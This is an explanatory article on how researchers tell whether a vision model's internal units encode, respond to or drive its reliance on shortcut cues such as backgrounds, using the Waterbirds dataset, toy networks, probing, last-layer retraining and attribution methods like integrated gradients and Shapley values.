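# Which input features a vision model's internal states track when shortcut cues drive its outputs

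## What does it mean to say that an internal state tracks a shortcut?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "waterbird" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The network can come to rely on anything in the pictures that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical networks that depended on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that depended on photographers' tags. Such networks tend to fail on pictures where the cue is missing or misleading.

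Accuracy on ordinary test images rarely exposes a shortcut, because the shortcut cue usually accompanies the label there too. Researchers therefore also examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and report findings such as "this neuron tracks the background". This could mean that the background can be read from the neuron's response, that the background caused the response, or that the network's answer depends on the response. The first two can be true without the third, and each claim needs a different experiment.

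### From pixels to a class score

A digital image enters the network as a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and outputs a new list. The list at a chosen layer is the image's representation at that layer. The last step, the readout, turns the final representation into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. For a representation with entries z₁ to z_d, a typical readout is

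score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + c,

where training has fixed the weights w and the constant c.

A unit is any single number that a researcher reads from a representation. It can be a neuron, which is one entry of the representation, or a projection onto a direction, which is a weighted sum of the entries. It can also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the representation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

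Attribution methods score each pixel or patch of an image by how much it contributed to a number the network computes, called the explanation target. The target may be a class score or the activation of one unit, and the two can yield different attribution maps for the same image.

Whether a part of the image counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A core feature is part of what the label means, while a shortcut cue is not, but still predicts the label in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the task were to name the habitat instead of the bird, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one. A network can exploit two kinds of cue, which the survey separates by origin. Some reflect a pattern in nature, such as waterbirds appearing more often on water, and others are accidents of data collection, such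 as a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures.

### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard test case comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, which includes an exact outline of every bird, and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

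In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the bird type. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set because they made the images themselves. With ordinary photographs, they could not have produced more examples of the rare combinations.

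Bird type and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, usually one that breaks the training correlation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. The average is high partly because they weighted each group by its share of the training data, where some combinations are rare. The gap did not appear in training accuracy, because the network made no errors on the training images in any group.

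Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, ran a more controlled version of the test with the smaller ResNet18, showing the trained network the same birds on both backgrounds. It recognised 91% of the waterbirds on water and 46% on land. They then varied the training set while keeping its size constant. When the two backgrounds were equally common for each bird type, the network recognised 83% of waterbirds on water and 84% on land. When every training bird appeared on its usual background, it recognised 94% and 22%. Because only the background differed, the gap measures the background's effect on the network's answer.

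### Encoding, cause and reliance

An internal state encodes a cue if the cue can be read from it. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the cue (water or land, for example) from the state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information. But the probe is not part of the network, which may have no step that does anything similar.

The claim that the cue caused the state is about how the image affects the unit. To test it, a researcher changes the background, keeps the bird the same, and checks whether the unit's activation changes.

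An output relies on a cue if changing only the cue changes the output. It relies on an internal state if altering that state while holding the rest of the network fixed changes the output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the same criterion to a bird classifier, which should give the same label when only the background is swapped. They allow the classifier to encode the background as long as it doesn't affect the readout.

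Much of the early work on this distinction concerned language. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encode linguistic properties that the task does not require. In synthetic tasks, probes recovered such properties well above chance even when the properties varied as random noise. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore removed a property from the representation and measured how the network's behaviour changed, rather than testing whether the property could be extracted. Ordinary probe results need not correlate with a property's importance to the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts. The removal must take out all of the targeted property and leave unrelated information intact.

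### An invented network with two units

A made-up example small enough to check by hand keeps the three claims apart. Let b be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let s be 1 for a water background and 0 for land. The invented network has two units,

h1 = b + 4s and h2 = 2b,

and its readout is

score = 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 = 2.5b + 6s.

It answers "waterbird" when the score exceeds 4.25, halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores. The training set has equal numbers of each bird type, and 95% of the birds match their background.

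| Image | Share of training set | h1 | h2 | Original score | Score from h2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 5 | 2 | 8.5 | 2 |

The network is right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image where the bird and background don't match, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

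The average of h1 is 1 + 4 × 0.95 = 4.8 for waterbirds and 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for landbirds, a difference of 4.6. Changing the bird while keeping the background moves h1 by only 1. The other 3.6 comes from the background, because a water background adds 4 to h1 and is 90 percentage points more common among waterbirds. A researcher who saw only the averages, and not the formulas, could mistake h1 for an excellent waterbird detector. A cut-off at 2.5 sorts 95% of the training birds correctly, but on a balanced test set it would be right only half the time.

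The unit h2 shows the opposite error. Its formula does not contain the background, so changing the background cannot affect it. Yet a probe that predicts "water" whenever h2 is 2 identifies the background correctly for 95% of the training images, so on these images h2 encodes the background in the sense that a probe measures.

### Why the strongest images and correlations mislead

Many researchers interpret a unit by collecting the images that activate it most. In the toy network, all of the top images for h1 and 95% of those for h2 show waterbirds on water. A reader who sees only those images could call either unit a bird detector or a water detector. Reversing the weights of h1 to give 4b + s would not settle which label is right, because the new unit peaks on the same images.

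Suppose bird and background matched in every training image. Let b be 1 for a waterbird and s be 1 for a water background, with both 0 otherwise. Any unit of the form a·b + c·s with a + c = 5 would then equal 5 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, so no statistic computed from those images could tell such units apart. Fel and colleagues built a real dataset of this kind, with 2,066 training birds whose backgrounds always match, and noted that the labels then give no basis for preferring the bird to the scene. DINOv2, a widely used image network, reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on this dataset.

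At 95% the exceptions still carry some information. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, explain how to use them with an example from brain research. An experimenter looks for a neural response to the ripeness of apples and happens to use a variety in which the ripe ones are red. A response to redness will then pass for a response to ripeness. The remedy is to include apples that stay green when ripe and to ask whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of a single colour. Pohl and colleagues measure this as conditional sensitivity, which for a unit h, the background s and the bird type b is

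I(s; h | b) / H(s | b).

Here H(s | b) is the uncertainty about the background that remains once the bird type is known, and I(s; h | b) is how much of that uncertainty the unit's value removes. For h2 in the toy network, the measure is about 0.71 without conditioning on b. Conditioning lowers it to zero, as it should for a unit that responds only to the bird.

The correction works only for features that someone thought to include. If waterbirds in the data were also larger in the frame than landbirds, holding the background fixed would not separate size from bird type. The correction also depends on a few images, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. For h1, the conditional measure is at its maximum of 1 for the background and, with the roles exchanged, for the bird as well, because the four values 0, 1, 4 and 5 reveal both. Information measures show that both features can be read from h1,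 but not that one of them moves the unit four times as far as the other. Changing each feature alone shows that difference.

Experiments with people suggest that the problem extends beyond toy networks. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine of the photographs that most strongly activate a unit in a real network. The participants then saw two copies of another such photograph, each with a square covering a different spot, and had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. They chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 60% for participants who had seen no example photographs and 50% for guessing. Natural photographs are often assumed to reveal little about what causes a unit to activate because features occur together in them, as dog eyes usually do with dog faces.

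Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found something similar for sparse-autoencoder features, with a language model as the judge. The judge had to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. On one bird dataset, with features from the DINOv3 network, it was right 66.3% of the time when given only the images that activate the feature most, and 73.0% when also given images that barely activate it. Adding images reconstructed from the representation with the feature turned up or down raised accuracy to 74.8%. For one feature, the ordinary examples were consistent with pale tail feathers, tail posture or flight, and the reconstructions showed the tail brightening towards white. The benefit from reconstructions was modest, and it disappeared on general photographs with the same network (76.9% without them, 76.2% with them). Most of the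 improvement on the bird dataset came from the images that barely activate the feature, which a set of top-activating images leaves out.

The difficulty remains even when we mark where in the image a unit responds. Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches and mix information among them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) points out that in these networks, the patch where a feature is most active often only accompanies the feature's cause.

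### When the readout changes

So far the toy network's answer has depended on the background through h1. If we keep both units unchanged but replace the readout with score = h2, answering "waterbird" when the score exceeds 1, the network classifies every group correctly, and worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 100%. The output no longer depends on h1 or the background. But h1 still equals b + 4s, so a probe can read the background from it as easily as before, and swapping the background still changes it by 4.

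An attribution map for h1 would be the same before and after the change. For a waterbird over water, exact attribution assigns the background 4 of h1's 5 points in both cases. A map for the class score would change, because the background contributes 6 of the 8.5 points before the change and none of the 2 points after it. A researcher who explained only h1 would therefore report a strong shortcut even though the network no longer uses one.

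The answer can depend on a unit without depending on the cue that dominates that unit. Suppose we add a third invented unit, h3 = s, and the readout is h1 − 4·h3, which equals b. Altering h1 alone changes this score, so the output depends on h1, and the background accounts for most of the variation in h1. But changing the background changes h1 and 4·h3 by the same amount, so the score stays the same. Showing that a cue drives a unit and that the unit drives the output is therefore not enough to show that the cue drives the output. Testing that requires changing the cue and checking whether the answer changes.

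Something close to the toy's change of readout happens in real networks. Le and colleagues kept every layer of their Waterbirds-trained ResNet18 fixed up to the final representation and refitted only the classification layer on data with balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%. They also computed the share of each neuron's attribution heatmap that falls on the background, and the average barely moved, from 0.45 to 0.42. They concluded that refitting changes how neurons combine but does not eliminate what the network had learned about the background. The heatmap score is weaker evidence than the accuracy, since it shows where an attribution method places a neuron's focus and does not involve changing the background. The main point does not depend on this score. Because the earlier layers were fixed, any neuron that remains in the final representation responds to every image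 exactly as it did before.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that what a state encodes can differ from what the output relies on within a single network, without retraining between the two measurements. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, which it did without error. This type of network represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and computes its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy. Yet copying such a token from a picture with two objects into the network's processing of a picture with one did not change the answer. In the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, the same kind of copying changed the answer from one to two. A probe's accuracy therefore can't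 be used as a stand-in for a state's influence. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one network, using simple shapes aligned to the patch grid and no shortcut, so the experiment doesn't provide an estimate of how often this mismatch occurs in ordinary classifiers.

The same caution applies to how much of a representation a feature takes up. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that reliably computed both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%.

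## What does a network store when a shortcut and the intended feature predict the same label?

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may have lost the information it needs to recognise the bird, or it may still hold that information but give it little weight in the readout. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases, so researchers have to examine the representation to tell which has happened. Experiments with artificial data, where every feature is known, have produced both outcomes.

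### An easy and a hard feature in one network

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to predict two features of the same input, a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which no weighted sum of the entries can determine. The remaining entries were noise. Each feature had its own output, and the two were statistically independent. After training, the networks predicted both without error on new inputs.

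In the last hidden layer, the two features play the same role, since each needs only a weighted sum and a cut-off to become an answer. Yet the easy feature accounts for about ten times as much of that layer's variation as the hard one. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the whole representation from the value of one feature. The variance explained by the feature is

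R² = 1 − (average squared distance from the representation to its prediction) / (average squared distance from the representation to its mean),

computed on inputs that the regression has not seen. If R² is 1, the feature alone determines the representation. If it is 0, knowing the feature does not help to predict the representation.

Linear decodability measures prediction in the opposite direction, from the representation to the feature. A feature is linearly decodable if comparing a weighted sum of the representation's entries with a cut-off recovers the feature accurately. A feature can score very differently on the two measures.

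### Variance and decodability in a small example

Take an invented bird classifier whose representation has two units,

u1 = 4s + b and u2 = 4s − b,

where s (water background) and b (waterbird) are again 1 or 0. The test set contains the four combinations equally often.

| Image | u1 | u2 | u1 − u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | 2 |
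| Waterbird on water | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A quantity that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a variance of 1/4. The background adds 16 × 1/4 = 4 to the variance of each unit, and the bird adds 1/4. Across both units, the background explains 8 of the 8.5 total variance, or 94%, and the bird explains 6%. But u1 − u2 always equals 2b, so a readout that thresholds this difference at 1 classifies every bird correctly.

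Neither unit alone can separate waterbirds from landbirds. The waterbirds have u1 values of 1 and 5 and the landbirds have values of 0 and 4, so no single cut-off separates them. A researcher who examined the units one at a time would find two background detectors.

Noise makes a feature with a small share of the variance harder to decode. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 enters each unit, the same readout misclassifies about 24% of the birds, while a background readout that adds the two units errs on only 0.2% of images. With a noise level of 0.1, both readouts are almost perfect, although the bird still explains only 6% of the variance. *Freeze then Train* (2022) describes the same difficulty in refitting a readout, where a core feature is harder to amplify if its share of the representation is smaller. One possible remedy is whitening, which rescales a representation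 so that it varies equally in every direction. In the noiseless example, this would raise the bird's share of the variance to one half. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening makes linear probes more robust to spurious correlations.

### Why the easy feature takes up more of the representation

Timing may explain the gap. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

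To separate the effect of timing from that of difficulty, some networks were trained on the hard feature alone until they had fully learned it, and then the easy one was added. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

Difficulty also matters because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To determine whether exactly one of two entries is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also detect either the first without the second or the second without the first. These methods leave different patterns in the representation, and a regression on the feature's final value misses some of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with every possible pattern of the entries that determine the hard feature. This alone did not close the gap between the easy and hard features. When they also trained the hard feature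 first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead.

Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

A feature that explains little of the variance in a network's representations can still have a large effect on its output. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the representations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This let them flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input, and its answer about the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. The hard, low-variance feature needed a smaller change than the easy one.

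The bias does not always favour the feature that is easiest to learn, so a researcher can't infer from a cue's simplicity alone that it dominates a particular representation. Plain convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, shape and texture represented colour most strongly, as expected. ResNets, which add skip connections between layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour fastest. The preference for shape reversed in a task with three objects and only two categories per property. Among the small networks, moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) combined with the Adam optimiser eventually gave the hard feature a slight advantage.

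### When one label rewards both features

Those networks had a separate output for each feature, so training penalised them for losing either one. But when a shortcut and the intended feature predict the same label, one of them may be enough to fit the training data.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this case with images of coloured, textured shapes. In some datasets colour and shape matched perfectly, and in others shape and texture did, so either cue in the pair was enough to determine the label. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 and used linear probes to measure how well each cue could be decoded from the upper layers. Colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was much easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. In some AlexNet layers, training made the cue that was harder to decode even less decodable,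 although it predicted the label perfectly.

Another test used lists of zeros and ones, where the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. These results suggest that the shortcut displaced the more predictive feature in this test. However, the networks had only 256 training examples, which is not many for learning a difficult rule.

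Recent theory makes it plausible that shortcuts displace intended features beyond that experiment. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network in which the true feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is on and the shortcut is a simple linear cue. The shortcut competes with the true feature during training and eventually suppresses it. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the shortcut inevitably dominates.

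### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that make a network more likely to rely on a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input.

In their artificial data, each cue was a number whose sign matched the label with a chosen probability, called its predictivity. They multiplied each cue by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 input dimensions and added the two results. Since the cues were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the trained network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

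With a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, networks still showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. Deeper networks showed more bias, and purely linear ones showed little. For very wide two-layer networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of

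a × μ,

where a is the cue's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A sufficiently available cue can therefore outweigh a more reliable one. The derivation replaces the ReLU network's exact formula with a polynomial and assumes little variation within each class, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet18 relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour was the more reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects do. On Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

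*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that shortcut features in real datasets are less predictive but more available than core features, and that they contribute more to the network's output after training converges. They can still dominate when the training method controls the margin, which is the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. Earlier theories had treated a preference for large margins as a main cause of shortcut learning.

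### Refitting only the readout

Experiments on photographs gave more encouraging results than those on artificial tasks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first train a network on the biased data as usual, then discard its readout and freeze all the other layers. Next, they fit a new linear readout on a small held-out set that contains each combination of label and cue equally often. In practice, they fit it ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

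On Waterbirds, this refit raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The recovery that Le and colleagues found with a ResNet18 comes from the same kind of refit.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks, with their original readouts, on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained at the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. A network trained only on birds that matched their backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94%, so even it could recognise the birds once the conflicting background was gone.

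These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested how much this mattered in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They fitted only a balanced readout to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they had also trained the earlier layers on Waterbirds. Most of the bird information was therefore available before the network was trained on images containing the shortcut, so Waterbirds is weak evidence that networks learn a core feature while a shortcut competes with it.

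Kirichenko and colleagues ran a better test of that question by training networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half held the core feature, which was a digit from a harder pair, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves predicted the same label in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. A refitted readout still recovered the digits and clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicles. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of the images, it recovered all three kinds of core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. In these experiments, the core feature became hard to recover only when the shortcut was both perfectly correlated with it and much easier to learn. In Hermann and Lampinen's test with zeros and ones,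 by contrast, the easy feature suppressed a more reliable one without predicting the label perfectly.

A successful refit shows that the frozen representation encodes the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can use, but not that the original readout used it. Izmailov and colleagues applied the same test to the background and could decode it with about 91% worst-group accuracy, so the representation encodes both features. They also compared ordinary training with the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss on the worst group. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, but barely changed it for the group method, from 90.6% to 90%. The group method had mostly improved the readout and had hardly changed how well the representation encoded the bird.

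Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why refitting the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out data are not fully balanced. Refitting helped when the held-out set had a better balance of groups than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. Their measurements did not support their initial suspicion that ordinary training squeezes each class into a single point and that fresh data would undo this. The refitted layer can pick out the core feature only if its data contain enough images where the two cues disagree. Hill and colleagues also note that the method assumes the network has learned both features.

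*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that refitting the readout reduced the weight on shortcut neurons relative to core-feature neurons in small networks where the two can be told apart. Larger networks may still rely partly on the shortcut after refitting. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that refitting raised accuracy on the worst group in a medical dataset, malignant skin lesions without a patch, from 64.38% to 85.84%, but questions whether this removed the influence of every unwanted feature.

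The core feature may also be hard to recover from the final vector. Convolutional networks usually produce this vector by averaging over positions in the image, which can mix a small object with a large background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) keeps the earlier layers frozen but learns a new way to weight the positions, and it outperforms refitting the readout alone. So a weak result from refitting only the readout does not necessarily mean that the network has lost the core feature.

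### Bird and background in the same neurons

*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) examined how three pretrained networks represent Waterbirds images. Linear classifiers could predict both the bird type and the background well from the representations, but it was difficult to remove the background information, even with full knowledge of where the background was in each image.

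Darbinyan and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly an attribution method linked them to the bird rather than the background. For a ResNet-50, a classifier fitted to all 2,048 neurons on the biased training set reached 60.2% worst-group accuracy. Keeping only the 100 neurons most closely linked to the bird raised this to 67.7%. A classifier fitted on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so deleting neurons closed only part of the gap. For DINOv2, keeping only the top-ranked neurons made the results worse. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that its individual neurons mix information about the bird and the background.

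A learned linear transformation then split the representation into parts for the label, the background and the remainder. Training it required background labels and a resampled training set in which all four groups counted equally. With the ResNet-50, a classifier that used only the label part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after that part was reduced to its 20 main directions of variation. Label and background information were largely separable, but along combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons.

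The invented units u1 and u2 show why this is compatible with successful refitting. Deleting either unit leaves the background in the other and makes the bird unreadable for a linear classifier, but the difference u1 − u2 contains the bird and no background. A readout needs only one useful combination of neurons, and refitting on a balanced dataset can find it. Deleting neurons works only if the neurons that encode the background encode nothing else.

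### What similarity, clustering and principal components report

Before they have a particular feature in mind, researchers often summarize the representation, commonly with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the representation varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the invented classifier, the first component is proportional to u1 + u2 and contains only the background, while the second is proportional to u1 − u2 and contains only the bird. Keeping only the first component would retain 94% of the variance but lose the bird.

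Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. When they kept only two components, the network still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature moved to later components. Darbinyan and colleagues studied real bird images and found that the main components of the original representations usually contain spurious features. A classifier fitted to the first 20 components of the ResNet-50 representation reached 51.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.2% from the full representation.

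Clustering and similarity measures have the same problem because they depend on distances. In the invented classifier, changing only the background moves an image by a squared distance of 32, and changing only the bird moves it by 2. Clustering would therefore sort the images by background, into water and land. If the explanation target were the squared distance between a landbird on land and a waterbird on water, exact attribution would assign 32 of the 34 to the background. The map would be correct about the distance, but a reader could learn almost nothing from it about whether the network can tell the birds apart.

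Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had a representation much like that of a network trained only on the easy one. *Representation Biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that networks trained on the same hard features can look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features. Switching to cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, produced similar biases.

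Sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because they are trained to minimise the squared error in reconstructing the representation, which favours features that explain a lot of variance. Lampinen and colleagues raise this as a likely problem but did not test it.

Altering the representation can confirm that a direction affects the output, but researchers usually use these same tools to choose which direction to alter. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong change to one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, making the changed feature look like the only cause. In the invented classifier, a probe for bird type fitted on balanced images would find u1 − u2 immediately, but researchers can't fit such a probe for a cue that nobody has labelled.

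## How is a single activation traced to the image regions that produced it?

Attribution methods usually start from a class score. To find out what activated a single unit, researchers apply the same methods to z(I), the unit's activation on the image I. The resulting map leaves out everything the network computes after the unit, so it cannot show whether the network's output depends on the unit.

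In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus traced single activations in a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image. They kept one strong activation of a filter, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. The nine image patches that most activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the reverse projections showed that the filter responded to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it.

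The value being traced has to be a single number, but a filter has an activation at every position in the image, and a sparse-autoencoder feature in a vision transformer has one for every token. Researchers therefore trace either the activation at one position, often the highest, or the sum over all positions. Tracing the sum gives more weight to evidence spread across the image, while tracing the highest activation tends to pick out a smaller region.

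### Gradients and baselines

The gradient ∂z/∂xᵢ measures how fast the activation changes when the value xᵢ of pixel i changes slightly. Multiplying it by xᵢ gives the pixel's contribution exactly if the unit is a plain weighted sum of the pixels. Most units are not, and their response can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

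f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although f would be 0 without it. A unit that a narrow strip of water activates fully would behave the same way on a photograph of a whole lake. No small change to the water would affect it, and a gradient map would miss the water.

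In vision transformers, gradients are also noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) selects small sets of sparse-autoencoder features by their estimated influence and measures how well each set accounts for a class score. Correcting the gradients used for selection raised this measure from 74.2% to 94.1% in a standard vision transformer.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat regions by starting from a baseline image x′, usually a black one. It blends the baseline into the real image step by step, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

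IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For the function above, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives x its full credit of 1. In practice, computing the average takes 20 to 300 passes through the network. The contributions add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness.

The baseline affects what the map can reveal about a shortcut. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets no credit, because the first factor in the formula is zero. A black border therefore gets no credit with a black baseline, even if it alone activates the unit. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline on which the output is close to zero. A black image usually meets this condition for class scores, but a feature that detects dark, empty backgrounds could be strongly active on it.

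### Covering patches alone and in combination

Occlusion covers part of the image and records how much the activation drops:

occlusion score of patch p = z(I) − z(I with p covered).

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the class probability and the summed activity of the strongest filter in the top convolutional layer. The filter's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that their reverse projection had picked out. Unlike a gradient map, this method changes the image and measures the effect. However, the grey square adds new content as well as hiding what was there, and the network may respond to the square itself.

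Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of two patches of water is enough to activate a unit fully, covering one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values handle this by measuring what a patch adds to every possible combination of the others. If z(S) is the activation when only the patches in S are visible and n is the number of patches, the value of patch p is

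φ_p = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [z(S with p) − z(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out p. Each of the two water patches now gets half the credit. The formula is far too expensive to compute exactly for the 256 patches of a typical image, so methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Many of these combinations look unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the attributions.

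Even without such distortion, two sound methods can give different answers. Suppose a unit's activation is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, so the unit activates only when both are present. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole activation to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input at every step from the baseline to the image. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each input, because neither has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. For a feature that requires both a bird and water, one method's map might show only one of the two regions while the other's shows both, even though both calculations are correct.

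### Working backwards through the layers

Grad-CAM calculates its map at an intermediate layer and then enlarges it to the size of the image. Let A_i^k be the activation of channel k at position i of that layer, which has n positions. The method averages the gradient over positions to get a weight for each channel, then uses the weights to combine the channels at each position:

α_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂z/∂A_i^k, and M_i = Σ_k α_k A_i^k.

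Researchers usually display only the positive part of M. The target is normally a class score, but it can be any unit in a later layer. The enlarged map is accurate only if each position in the layer represents the same position in the image. This is roughly true of many convolutional networks, although their final grid may have only 7 × 7 positions. It can be false in a vision transformer.

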